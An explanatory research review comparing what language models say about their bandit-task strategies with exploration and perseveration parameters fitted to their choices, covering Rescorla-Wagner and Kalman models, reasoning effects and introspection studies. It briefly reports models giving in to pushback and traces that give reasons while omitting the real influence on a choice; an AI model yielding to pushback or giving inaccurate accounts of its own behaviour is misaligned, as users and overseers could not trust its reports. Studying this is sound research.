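# Comparing what language models say about their strategy with the parameters fitted to their choices

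## Bandit tasks, fitted parameters and the two kinds of verbal account

When a language model makes the same kind of choice many times, researchers can estimate from its choices how quickly it learns from rewards, how much it experiments and how strongly it tends to repeat itself. The model may also write about how it is choosing. It is not obvious that this account matches the estimates, though one would expect it to.

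The usual task for studying this is the multi-armed bandit, named after "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine. A player faces several machines, or arms, and can learn what each one pays only by playing it. The player can choose the arm that has done best so far (exploitation) or try another (exploration), which may earn less now but can reveal a better arm. Psychologists have long used bandit tasks to study how people balance the two, and the same tasks work on language models with little change.

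### A bandit inside a prompt

A bandit task can be given to a language model entirely as text. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) told DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 that they were space explorers choosing between Planet X and Planet Y in search of gold coins. Their example prompt lists three past trials: the model found 100 coins on X in trial 1, nothing on X in trial 2 and nothing on Y in trial 3. The prompt then asks which planet it wants to visit in trial 4. After each answer, the experimenters' program works out the reward, adds a line to the list and sends the longer prompt back. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so it can learn about the planets only from the list. Wang and colleagues made 200 runs of 100 trials each per condition. In one version, both planets gave coins a quarter of the time; in the other, X gave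 coins three quarters of the time and Y a quarter.

The wording of the prompt considerably affects how well a model explores. In *Can large language models explore in-context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) ran bandit tasks on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all now long outdated. They varied whether the prompt listed every past round or gave only a count and an average for each arm, whether it hinted at the need to explore, and whether the model could reason in writing before it answered. Only GPT-4 with the hint, the averages and the written reasoning explored satisfactorily. Most of the other combinations settled on an arm early and never returned to the best one, much like a greedy algorithm, which always takes the arm with the best average so far.

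Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found in *Semantic Bandits* that language models explore less when the arms have informative names. This helps when the names fit the rewards but seriously hurts performance when they do not. A parameter fitted to a model's choices therefore describes that model under that prompt, and may not reflect a fixed trait.

### From choices to parameters

To get numbers out of choices, researchers write down a formula that could have produced them. The standard starting point has two parts. The first is a learning rule, the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which keeps an estimated value Q for each arm and corrects it after every reward r:

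Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The term in brackets is the surprise, the difference between the reward received and the reward predicted by the chosen arm's value. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that difference added to the value. The value hardly changes when α is near 0 and nearly equals the latest reward when α is near 1. The values of the other arms stay the same.

The second part, the softmax rule, turns values into probabilities of choice. For two arms it reads:

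P(X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_X − Q_Y)))

The inverse temperature β sets how strictly choices follow the values. At β = 0, the rule picks either arm with equal probability, whatever their values. As β grows, it picks the higher-valued arm more often, until the choice is effectively greedy.

In a worked example using the planets, coins count as a reward of 1 and no coins as 0, both values start at zero, and the parameters are α = 0.5 and β = 2.

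| Trial | Q_X before choice | Q_Y before choice | P(X) | Choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | X | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.73 | X | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.62 | Y | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.62 | ? | |

The win in trial 1 moves X's value halfway from 0 to 1, to 0.5. The loss in trial 2 moves it halfway back to 0, to 0.25. Y's value stays at 0 after trial 3 because the predicted and actual rewards were both 0.

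Fitting runs this calculation in reverse. The choices are known and α and β are not, so a program looks for the values that make the choices most probable. With the numbers above, the sequence X, X, Y has probability 0.50 × 0.73 × 0.38, or about 0.14. If β is raised to 10, the probability drops to about 0.04, because a player with that β would almost certainly have stayed with X in trial 3. The lower β therefore fits these choices better.

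Three choices are far too few to settle anything, though. After a win and then a loss on the same arm, the arm's value is α(1 − α), which is 0.09 for both α = 0.1 and α = 0.9. The first learner barely raised the value after the win, and the second raised it a lot but then lowered it almost as much after the loss. Both therefore make the same predictions for trials 3 and 4. They differ only in trial 2, when the first puts X at 0.1 and the second at 0.9, so telling them apart takes many such trials.

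A low β captures random exploration, in which the player tries other arms through noise, regardless of what the player could learn from them. Directed exploration means picking an arm because little is known about it. *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* (Chakroun, Mathar and colleagues, 2020) models this by adding a bonus to each arm's value, equal to a weight φ times the uncertainty about that arm. It also adds a fixed bonus, ρ, to the arm the player chose last, to capture perseveration, which is repeating a choice beyond what its value warrants.

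In trial 3 of the example, Planet Y is still unvisited, so a positive φ makes the player more likely to choose it. If Y's bonus exceeds X's by 0.3, the probability of choosing Y rises from 0.38 to 0.52. X was the last choice, so a ρ of 0.2 on its own raises the probability of choosing X from 0.62 to 0.71. A negative φ would mean that the player avoids arms it knows little about.

There is some evidence that these parameters measure different things, at least in people. Chakroun and colleagues gave 31 men the drug L-dopa, which raises dopamine, and found that it lowered φ but found no effect on β or ρ. They also found that including ρ improved the fit and made φ easier to interpret. This makes sense because a player who keeps repeating one arm also stays away from the arms it has not seen lately, which are the uncertain ones. Without ρ in the formula, plain repetition can look like a dislike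 of uncertainty.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule does not track uncertainty, so φ needs a learning rule that does. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fit β, φ and ρ to language models with such a rule, the Kalman filter. The share of the surprise that enters the value changes from trial to trial under this rule, so a study that uses it reports no single α. Studies using Rescorla-Wagner often report α but no φ.

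The move to Planet Y in trial 3 could be a random slip, if β is low, or a visit to the less familiar planet, if φ is positive. It could also follow a simpler rule, which is to stay after a win and shift after a loss. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) includes this rule among its basic models of the bandit task. The sequence X, X, Y fits the rule perfectly, and the rule needs no stored values.

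Wilson and Collins describe models of choice as "algorithmic hypotheses", and fitting can compare only the hypotheses that researchers have written down. If the real process is not among them, the models are misspecified, but fitting still returns values for α and β. Zhang and colleagues accept this limitation for language models and treat the fitted parameters as a projection of the choices onto a few interpretable dimensions. They do not assume that a language model with human-like parameters works as a human does.

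### Reasoning traces and self-reports

Verbal accounts could help here, because a model could in principle report whether it chose Planet Y by chance, to learn more about it, or because Planet X had given lower rewards than expected. It might report this on two quite different occasions.

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes before it chooses. Experimenters can often switch it on or off with a line in the prompt. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), an experiment on matching pennies (a game that rewards unpredictable play), uses two versions of the prompt. One asks for only the letter of the choice, and the other tells the model to think step by step and then name its choice in a fixed closing sentence. Zhang and colleagues asked models without built-in reasoning to "think out loud" before each choice. Wang and colleagues allowed only a single token of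 output, so their runs contain choices without any accompanying text.

A self-report is a model's answer to a question about how it chooses, asked when it is not making choices. The question may come after a run or without one. Either kind of verbal account can contain a stated strategy, such as "I visit the planet I know least about."

A language model generates each piece of text based on the text before it. The trace is already part of the model's input when it names a planet, so it can influence the choice, though separate experiments are needed to show whether it does. A self-report given after the run cannot have influenced anything in it.

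A trace may be right because the model writes out the averages and the fact that it has visited Y only once, and the choice of Y follows from those steps. A trace may also leave out what determined the choice. Wang and colleagues found that on the first trial their models almost always chose Planet X, which the prompt names first. A trace could give a plausible reason for choosing X without mentioning the order.

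Self-reports can go wrong in more ways. If the model can see the list of its past choices, it can read a correct description off the list, but so could anyone else. If it can't see the list, it may have some information about its own tendencies, or it may be repeating textbook advice on bandit tasks. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggested that some of their prompt wordings might help by calling up a model's knowledge of bandit algorithms. A question about strategy could easily do the same, and the answer would then describe good play in general.

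### The dispute in psychology

Psychologists have argued over the same problem in people for half a century. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the classic case against such reports, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people who explain their own behaviour mostly apply a theory about what would plausibly cause it, rather than consult a memory of what went on in their heads. In one of their studies, passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row, and preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the experimenters suggested it.

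Such explanations can still be correct if the theory happens to fit. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test, under which an accurate report is evidence of privileged access (knowledge of oneself that an outside observer lacks) only if it is more accurate than what the observer can work out. They based the test on an experiment in which people judged a job applicant and then said what had influenced them. For judgments of intelligence, these accounts correlated 0.94 with the true influences, but outsiders who had only a brief description of each factor did just as well, at 0.98. For judgments of liking, the accounts correlated −0.31 with the true influences, and the outsiders again did about as well as the people making the judgments.

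Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied to Nisbett and Wilson that the accuracy of verbal reports depends greatly on how people are asked for them. People who think aloud while working report what is in their short-term memory, and these reports tend to match what they do. In one card-sorting experiment they cite, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. A general question after a long series of trials, such as "How did you do these tasks?", can lead people to theorise instead, perhaps from general knowledge of how one ought to do the task. Ericsson and Simon argued that many of Nisbett and Wilson's cases relied on such questions, or on comparisons between groups that no single participant could have made.

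A language model's trace is like a person thinking aloud, and its self-report is like a person answering questions later. The argument for trusting what people say while thinking aloud is harder to apply to traces, because it rests on a theory of human short-term memory and on the claim that thinking aloud slows thought a little but doesn't otherwise change it. Asking a language model for a trace may change its choices.

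### What a disagreement would be about

Suppose a model plays a few hundred trials and keeps writing that it is choosing the planet it knows least about, but its fitted φ is zero. Under this formula, that value means that uncertainty about an arm did not raise the model's chance of choosing it over the whole run, whereas the sentence in the trace gives a reason for one choice. Both could be true, for instance if the model acts on that reason in the first few trials and hardly ever afterwards, or if it is mistaken about which planet it knows least about.

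A model's account of its strategy may agree with its fitted parameters, as when it says it is curious about unfamiliar arms and φ is clearly positive. The two may also conflict, as they seem to here, or have no bearing on each other. For example, "I balance exploration and exploitation" is compatible with almost any values of φ and β, and a self-report collected under one prompt may be irrelevant to parameters fitted under another.

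## Estimating the parameters with reasoning switched off and on

A φ of zero is evidence against a model's claim to seek out unfamiliar arms only if the fit would have given a higher φ if the claim were true. That depends on the learning rule, the choice rule and the task, which researchers choose before fitting. In the fullest example, Zhang and colleagues fitted one formula to language models with and without reasoning, to people, and to simple bandit algorithms they had programmed themselves.

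The first task has two slot machines and lasts ten choices. Each machine's payouts vary around an average that stays fixed throughout the game, and usually one machine is clearly better. Each language model played 300 of these games per condition. The second task has four machines, whose averages start at 20, 40, 60 and 80 points and then drift, so the worst machine can later become the best. Each model played it 15 times per condition, with 300 choices each time. The human data came from earlier experiments with the same tasks. For the second task, the data came from the 31 men studied by Chakroun and colleagues, when they were tested without the drug.

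GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 have no built-in reasoning, so Zhang and colleagues varied the prompt, either asking for only a machine's number or inviting the model to think out loud first. For o3-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which have built-in reasoning, they kept the prompt constant and changed a setting instead. They turned reasoning off or on for Gemini-2.5-Flash but set it to low or high effort for o3-mini, which therefore has no true "off" condition. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

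### The learning rule and the three choice rules

The Kalman filter stores two numbers for each arm, an estimated value Q and a standard deviation S, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. After a reward r from the chosen arm, it updates both:

κ = S² / (S² + σ²)

Q ← Q + κ(r − Q)

S² ← (1 − κ)S²

Here σ² is the variance of an arm's rewards around its average. The gain κ sets the size of each update, as α does in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, but it is calculated from S and σ² rather than fitted. In the two-armed task S starts at 10 and σ² is 10, so κ is 0.91 for the first reward from an arm, 0.48 for the second and 0.32 for the third. Q therefore stays close to the plain average of the rewards so far. In the four-armed task the filter also allows for drift. After every round it moves each Q slightly towards 50 and adds some uncertainty to every arm, so the uncertainty about an arm grows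 while the player doesn't choose it.

Zhang and colleagues then compared three rules for turning Q and S into the probability of choosing arm k:

SM-1: P(k) ∝ exp(β Q_k)

SM-2: P(k) ∝ exp(β [Q_k + φ S_k])

SM-3: P(k) ∝ exp(β [Q_k + φ S_k + ρ L_k])

L_k is 1 for the arm chosen last and 0 for the others. The sign ∝ means that each arm's probability is its term divided by the sum of the terms for all arms. With two arms, SM-1 is the softmax rule from the planets example.

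Since φ and ρ are inside the brackets with Q, they are on the scale of the rewards. A φ of 1 makes one point of standard deviation count as much as one point of reward, and a ρ of 5 adds five points to the value of the arm chosen last. β also depends on the scale of the rewards. A β of 0.4 would be low for the planets, where the reward is 0 or 1, but here one arm often leads by ten points, and the same β then gives the better arm a 0.98 probability of being chosen.

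In one of the sample traces that Zhang and colleagues print, machine 1 had given rewards of −8 and −6, and machine 2 had given −8, 0 and −9. Gemini wrote that machine 2 had a slightly better average, but that it would try machine 1 because it had played that machine less. The filter estimates a value of −6.7 for machine 1 and −5.5 for machine 2, with standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.8. With the β of 0.30 and φ of 1.67 that Zhang and colleagues estimated for Gemini-2.0-Flash thinking out loud, and ignoring ρ, the uncertainty bonus raises the probability of choosing machine 1 from 0.41 to 0.46. The trace gives a definite reason for the choice, but under the fitted formula the choice is close to a coin toss. The estimate of φ combines small shifts like this one over some 3,000 choices, so a single choice can neither confirm nor refute it.

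### Estimation and recovery

Zhang and colleagues set the constants of the Kalman filter to the true values of each task and estimated only β, φ and ρ. In effect, they assumed that every player learns like an ideal observer who knows how noisy the rewards are and how fast they drift. If a language model gave too much weight to the latest reward, the fit could only account for this through β, φ or ρ. Their results therefore can't be used to test what a model says about how quickly it learns.

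Ten choices are too few to estimate three parameters, so the fit pools information across runs using hierarchical Bayesian estimation. This method assumes that each run has its own β, φ and ρ, and that these come from a bell curve shared by all runs of the same player type. It estimates the centre and width of that curve along with each run's values. The estimates for a run with few informative choices end up close to the group average. The result for each parameter is a range of plausible values, which Zhang and colleagues summarise with a mean and a standard deviation.

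The method was tested by parameter recovery, in which players are simulated with known parameters to check whether the fit recovers them. The simulation had 100 players making 300 choices each in the four-armed task, with group-average parameters equal to the human estimates.

| Parameter (group average) | True value | Recovered value |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.168 | 0.171 |
| φ | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| ρ | 5.450 | 5.412 |

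Parameter recovery is very good, but it was tested only on players who really follow SM-3 and have roughly human parameters. The fitted parameters of several language models were far from that range, with φ as low as −10, and the test did not cover the ten-choice games.

### What reasoning changed

The averages below are for SM-3. For o3-mini, "off" means low effort and "on" means high effort.

| Player | Reasoning | β, two arms | φ, two arms | ρ, two arms | β, four arms | φ, four arms | ρ, four arms |
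|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | off | 0.21 | −0.26 | 0.59 | 0.09 | −7.98 | 6.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | on | 0.29 | 0.11 | −0.10 | 0.04 | −10.46 | 2.40 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | off | 0.26 | −0.11 | 1.10 | 0.08 | −6.06 | 10.93 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | on | 0.30 | 1.67 | 1.94 | 0.10 | −2.76 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | off | 0.27 | −0.22 | 0.52 | 0.14 | −4.42 | −0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | on | 0.32 | 2.55 | 2.02 | 0.09 | −3.46 | 0.82 |
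| o3-mini | off | 0.38 | 1.20 | 3.91 | 0.07 | −6.56 | 12.08 |
| o3-mini | on | 0.42 | 2.56 | 4.64 | 0.10 | −4.19 | −3.69 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | off | 0.15 | 0.36 | 2.41 | 0.10 | −4.19 | 4.64 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | on | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.24 | 0.11 | −2.93 | −2.06 |
| People | | 0.44 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 5.45 |

In the two-armed task, reasoning raised both β and φ in all five models. The higher β means that their choices followed the estimated values more strictly, and so were less random. The higher φ means that they were more drawn to the arm they knew less about. Zhang and colleagues sometimes use β as a label for the amount of random exploration, which can mislead because random exploration falls as β rises.

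Zhang and colleagues describe this as a shift towards human behaviour. That is true of Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose β and φ almost exactly matched the human values. But GPT-4o-mini's φ stayed close to zero, while DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini ended up with more than twice the human φ. The extra exploration also didn't always improve scores in such short games. DeepSeek-V3's average loss compared with always choosing the better machine rose from 10.9 to 16.6 points per game.

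The rise in φ seems robust. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a probit model, a choice rule in which noise can depend on the total uncertainty, and its weight on the less familiar arm also rose in all five language models. The same trend appeared when they extended the two-armed game to 300 choices. Changing the sampling temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks its next word, made no systematic difference to the parameters, so β measures something other than sampling temperature.

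A formula that tracks only how fast a player's noise decreases as an arm becomes familiar gave a less clear result. By that measure, o3-mini explored too little, although its φ was at or above the human level. Whether a model is right to say that it "explores a lot" could therefore depend on the formula used.

The four-armed task gave quite different results. φ was negative for every language model, with or without reasoning, but 0.88 for people. Reasoning moved φ towards zero in four of the five models and away from zero in GPT-4o-mini. The models did not perseverate consistently. ρ ranged from below zero to 12, and reasoning raised it in some models and lowered it in others, as it had with two arms.

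Prediction scores in Zhang's *Online Appendix for “Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans”* suggest that GPT-4o-mini without reasoning had a low β in this task because its choices had little to do with the values, not because they were random. Zhang and colleagues instead conclude from the low β of language models that they chose more randomly than people. The scores measure how well a formula predicts the choices of a run it was not fitted to. SM-1, which uses values alone, gave GPT-4o-mini's actual choices a typical probability of 0.36, not much better than the 0.25 of a blind guess. Adding the uncertainty term raised this to 0.94, while for people even the full SM-3 reached only 0.54.

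The model probably stayed with one machine for long stretches, which a strongly negative φ predicts about as well as a positive ρ does. In the human data, the estimate of φ also depends on whether the formula includes ρ, though to a lesser extent. It was 0.16 under SM-2 and rose to 0.88 once ρ was included. With reasoning, GPT-4o-mini became less predictable (0.73) and lost about a third fewer points.

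### Fitting the formula to known algorithms

A language model's true φ is unknown, but a bandit algorithm's rule is written in its code. Zhang and colleagues simulated three bandit algorithms and fitted SM-3 to their choices. The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) adds a bonus to each arm's average reward and picks the arm with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as that arm is chosen more often. Thompson sampling randomly draws a plausible average for each arm, from a wider range when there is less data on that arm, and picks the arm with the highest draw. The ε-greedy algorithm picks an arm at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the best arm so far.

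SM-3 contains none of these rules, so all three fits are misspecified. Some results still make sense. In the two-armed task, UCB had a φ of 1.40, and in longer games the β of ε-greedy fell steadily from 0.70 to 0.01 as ε rose from 0 to 0.9. Other results would mislead anyone who interpreted the parameters literally.

Zhang's online appendix lists the fits for UCB with bonuses of different sizes in two-armed games of 300 choices. The constant c is under a square root, so raising it from 1 to 8 makes the bonus almost three times as large.

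| c | β | φ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.78 | 4.78 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.26 | 4.68 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 4.68 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 6.16 |

UCB makes no random choices after its opening moves, and raising c makes its exploration more directed. Yet as c rose, both φ and β fell, as if the algorithm had become noisier. The fitted φ had the right sign at every c, but ranking the four versions by it would have nearly reversed their true order. Similarly, if a language model wrote that it was exploring unfamiliar arms more eagerly, and did so by a rule like UCB's, the fit could make its choices look more random.

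ρ is also positive for all three algorithms in the ten-choice games, at 0.60 for UCB, 0.80 for Thompson sampling and 0.93 for ε-greedy, although only the value for UCB is more than two standard deviations above zero. None of the three has any bonus for repetition. Zhang and colleagues explain that the algorithms tend to favour whichever arm is ahead and so keep choosing it until new rewards change the order. A positive ρ is therefore compatible with a model's statement that it picks the best arm each time and has no habit of repeating itself. With four drifting arms, ρ turned negative for UCB and Thompson sampling, so it depends on the task as well as on the rule.

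The most awkward estimate is UCB's φ of −9.98 in the four-armed task. This is probably because UCB assumes fixed averages, so its bonus depends mainly on how many times it has tried an arm and very little on how long ago. The Kalman filter models the drift and treats a neglected arm as highly uncertain. UCB therefore avoids arms that are uncertain by the filter's measure, even though its own rule favours uncertain arms.

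The same could be true of the language models, whose prompt mentioned "uncertain rewards over time" but did not describe the drift. Their negative φ shows that they went back to neglected arms less often than the drift warranted, but uncertainty, as they assessed it, may still have influenced their choices.

### Separating the search for evidence from its use

In a bandit task, each choice both earns points and gathers information. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated the two. Their game has four buttons. One shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, which earns nothing, and then says which one is biased. A random selection of buttons is hidden in each round, so the player can't always press the same one. Forty-six people played 100 games each,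 and eight language models played at least 1,400 games each at both low and high reasoning effort.

The formula that Guiomar and colleagues fitted starts from the exact probability, by Bayes' rule, that each button is the biased one. It then allows for several departures from ideal play:

- A memory parameter is zero if all rounds count equally, positive if recent rounds count more and negative if early rounds do. Guiomar and colleagues call it β, but it has nothing to do with inverse temperature.
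- Two gains, m for the presses and κ_f for the final answer, set how strictly choices follow the player's beliefs. They are the nearest thing here to inverse temperature.
- A repetition parameter γ resembles ρ.
- Bias weights capture a liking for particular buttons, such as A, whatever the evidence.

There is no counterpart to φ. In this game the best button to press is the visible one most likely to be biased, so a bonus for uncertainty would not help.

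High effort raised κ_f in all eight models. In GPT-5, for instance, it rose from 0.67 to 2.06, compared with 1.71 for people. At high effort, the gain for presses was still far below the human value of 1.74 in every model. Reasoning thus improved how the models used evidence much more than how they looked for it. Guiomar and colleagues calculated that reasoning cut the losses from poor final answers by 10.9 percentage points and the losses from poor presses by only 3.0.

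γ fell in seven of the eight models and stayed at 0.05 in the other. That is the lowest value the fit allowed, so it could not have detected a model that avoided repeating itself, as some did in the four-armed bandit.

Guiomar and colleagues checked their formula more broadly than Zhang and colleagues did. They ran recovery tests at each player's fitted values and found that the memory parameter is hard to estimate for players who answer almost at random. They also simulated games from the fitted parameters. Across players, the simulated losses correlated with the real ones at 0.95 for final answers and 0.75 for presses.

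In two traces printed in the paper, gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, answered at low and high reasoning effort after the same 15 rounds of evidence. Button C had shown red in the first two rounds and in five of its seven presses overall, while button A had shown red in three of its four. At low effort, the model wrote only that C had been red twice, and answered C. At high effort, it listed every round, counted the reds for each button and answered A, which was correct.

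The fitted memory parameters match these traces fairly well. At low effort the value is −2.34, so the second round counts about a tenth as much as the first, and later rounds hardly count at all. At high effort it is −0.05, so the fifteenth round still counts about half as much as the first, although the written tally weights every round equally.

The longer trace differs from the fitted formula, however, in how it combines the rounds. The model compared the share of reds, 0.75 for A and 0.71 for C, whereas the formula uses Bayes' rule. Both methods favour A in this game. They would favour different buttons if one had been red in its only press and another in eight of nine, because the first has the higher share of reds but the second is much more likely to be biased. A memory parameter near zero therefore supports the model's account of which rounds it considered, but is not evidence about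 how it combined them.

### Reasoning in the Iowa Gambling Task

Sometimes a model without reasoning shows no strategy worth fitting. In *Value Sensitivity and Outcome Integration*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave three language models the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw from four decks of cards and must learn which decks pay in the long run. Each model simulated 48 participants with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and 48 without it. The researchers replaced the usual deck names with random letters so that the models could not rely on what they had read about this well-known test.

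Without the reasoning prompt, GLM-4-Flash and GLM-Zero-Preview repeated the same choices whatever the results, and Zhang, Hou and colleagues excluded those runs. They fitted the Value plus Sequential Exploration model to the remaining runs and to the choices of 1,763 Chinese students. This model separates following values, choosing at random and returning to decks not tried for a while. It predicted the choices of both groups better than four alternative models. The language models chose more consistently than the students but made less use of older outcomes.

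The higher consistency is not really comparable with the low β values that most language models had in the bandit tasks, even though the two seem to conflict, because the tasks, the formulas and the language models all differ. The parameter that this model calls a learning rate is not comparable with the α of the Rescorla-Wagner rule either, because it concerns exploration.

### Taking words and parameters from the same runs

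When comparing what a model says with what it chooses, a model with reasoning on counts as a different player from the same model with reasoning off. Changing one line in the prompt raised DeepSeek-V3's φ in the two-armed task from −0.22 to 2.55. If DeepSeek-V3 said that it likes to try the machine it knows less about, the statement would be wrong for the runs before the change and right for the runs after it.

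A model's internal activations also provide some evidence for this. Guiomar and colleagues trained simple statistical models to identify gpt-oss-20b's choice of button from its activations. These worked well at the effort level they were trained on and failed almost completely at the other. The failure may partly reflect differences in the text, since the activations came from the last few words of each trace.

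Traces should therefore come from the same runs as the parameters, and a self-report should at least come from the same model, prompt and reasoning setting. Parameters from runs without any text, such as those of Wang and colleagues, cannot be compared with a trace.

The prompt that Zhang and colleagues used lists the model's past choices and rewards but not its past reasoning traces. If a model wrote in round 3 that it would test machine 2 twice more, it could not see that plan in round 4. Failing to carry out the plan would then be only weak evidence that the model had not meant it.

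Zhang and colleagues and Guiomar and colleagues both had traces suitable for a comparison, but neither group sorted them by the strategy they express. The findings that Zhang, Hou and colleagues summarise also concern winnings and fitted parameters. All three studies therefore supply only the behavioural half of the comparison.

The reasons in the traces would have been worth coding. In the DeepSeek trace that Zhang and colleagues print, machine 1 had paid 5 and 12 and machine 2 had paid 10. DeepSeek chose machine 2 and gave its higher average as the only reason, which is a greedy strategy. It had also tried machine 2 less often, so the same choice fits a positive φ. DeepSeek-V3's φ of 2.55 can't come entirely from choices like this one, because a purely greedy player's choices can be explained without an uncertainty bonus. If DeepSeek gave greedy reasons in nearly all of its traces, its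 stated strategy would conflict with its fitted parameters. If it mentioned in many of them how little it knew about a machine, as Gemini did, the two would agree.

Zhang and colleagues simulated UCB, an algorithm whose rule they knew, and fitted parameters to its choices. Researchers could do the same with the rule a language model states, which would make it fairer to compare the model's stated strategy with the parameters fitted to its own choices.

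## Collecting the words and turning them into predicted parameters

Researchers can simulate a stated strategy only if it is definite enough to run as a program. "I balance exploration and exploitation" is too vague because it doesn't specify which machine to choose on any trial. "I pick the machine with the higher average" is nearly definite enough, but researchers must still decide how to handle ties and machines with no record yet. How definite a statement is depends partly on when and how researchers ask for it.

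### Ways of asking

Zhang and colleagues collected a trace before every choice, up to 3,000 per model in the two-armed task, so each trace can be matched to a known choice and history. But a trace usually gives a reason for only one choice, and many rules are consistent with that reason. In one printed ChatGPT trace, machine 1 had returned 21 and 24 points and machine 2 had returned 6, and the model chose machine 1 for its higher average. A greedy player would give this reason, but so would a player with a large φ, because no plausible uncertainty bonus would offset a lead of more than 16 points.

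Their prompt also gives the model the role of "a real human agent", so the traces may describe the model's prediction of how a person would play. This isn't a problem when the choices come from the same prompt, but it would be if researchers compared those choices with a self-report collected without the role.

People state general rules more often when they talk once before a game than when they talk before every move. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Most of them played against GPT-5.2. About 20% of their statements set out a rule for the game when they could chat only before the first round, compared with about 3% when they could chat before every round. These were people talking to a partner, not models explaining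 themselves to a researcher, but it seems sensible to ask a model for its rule at least once, even if it also writes traces.

The providers of many commercial models return only summaries of the reasoning trace, including those of Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the three commercial models in *Do Language Models Mix?*. If a summary leaves out a passing remark that one machine has been played less, coders will count too few exploratory reasons. A reason's presence in a summary is therefore better evidence than its absence.

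Asking a model about its strategy after the task gets a general rule in a single answer and cannot affect the run. Researchers can also ask for a number. A rating such as "7 out of 10 for exploration" has no unit, and two models may use the scale differently, so it is better to ask for a frequency in a defined situation, such as how many times in 100 the model would take the machine with the lower average. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict such rates for nine kinds of behaviour, including giving in to pushback. The predictions had almost no correlation with the measured rates (0.04). The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test items, so concrete questions seem to help.

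The most concrete question gives the model a made-up history and asks what it would choose. *Looking Inward* (2024) used questions of this form, which began "suppose you were asked" followed by a prompt. In a bandit task the answers would be choices, so researchers could fit the usual formula to them without coding or translation. But the model may simply play the imaginary trial. Agreement would then show that it plays consistently, but not that it can say what rule it follows. An experiment reviewed in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) instead asked models to predict which of two equally applicable decision rules they would use. All of them did only marginally better than chance.

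### What the model can see when it answers

If the model is asked about its strategy in the same conversation as the run, it can infer the strategy from the list of past choices and rewards. Its report will then probably agree with the fitted parameters, since both come from the same list.

Researchers can test how much an answer depends on the list by giving the model another player's list, presenting it as the model's own, and asking the same question. If the answer changes to fit the new list, the model is inferring its strategy from the list. They could also apply Nisbett and Wilson's test by giving the original list to a different model, asking it to describe the player, and checking whether the first model's report is more accurate than the second model's description.

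Asking in a new conversation removes the list, but then the model can report only how it would generally play. The question also has to use the original wording of the task, because small changes to a bandit prompt can change how a model plays.

Asking during the run creates a different problem, because the answer becomes part of the prompt for every later choice. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked language models for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, because they knew of studies in which asking people for their beliefs affected what they did next.

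There is good evidence that models react strongly to text about their own past behavior. In one task in *Do Language Models Mix?*, six models chose between two letters ten times in a row with given probabilities. When the probabilities were equal and the models could see their earlier choices, five of the six switched letters between 80% and 99% of the time, while coin flips would switch half the time. When one letter had a probability of one third, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 runs, compared with about 12 runs for independent draws. A model that has just written "I explore 20% of the time" could similarly start to explore on exactly two choices in ten, whatever it was doing before.

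A conversation with a language model is entirely text, so researchers can keep the question from affecting the run by asking it in a copy and continuing the original without it. They can also ask in a hundred copies to see how much the answers vary. Each copy still contains the list of past choices, however, so the model can still infer its strategy from that list.

### Sorting traces into strategies

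Thousands of traces need sorting into categories such as greedy, information-seeking, repeating or random. The easiest method is a keyword search, which finds mentions of an idea whether or not the model acted on it. *Do Language Models Mix?* searched replies for words such as "equilibrium" and "coin", and its author also read 68 of them. In all 48 of those from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Claude Haiku in the column player's role, the model worked out the right mix of actions and then argued for a single action. In one reply, the model noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then picked an action because it had to pick one. A search for "coin" would count that reply, although the model did not randomise. Searching for "explore" is just as unreliable in a bandit task, since a model may write that it does not need to explore further.

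Anwar and Georgalos also used a rule-based classifier, but their categories were the strategies of the game itself, so each category predicts a particular move. They checked the classifier's output against independent human coding. When they compared stated rules with the decisions that followed, they found that people almost always kept promises to cooperate but carried out threats only about half the time when the partner defected.

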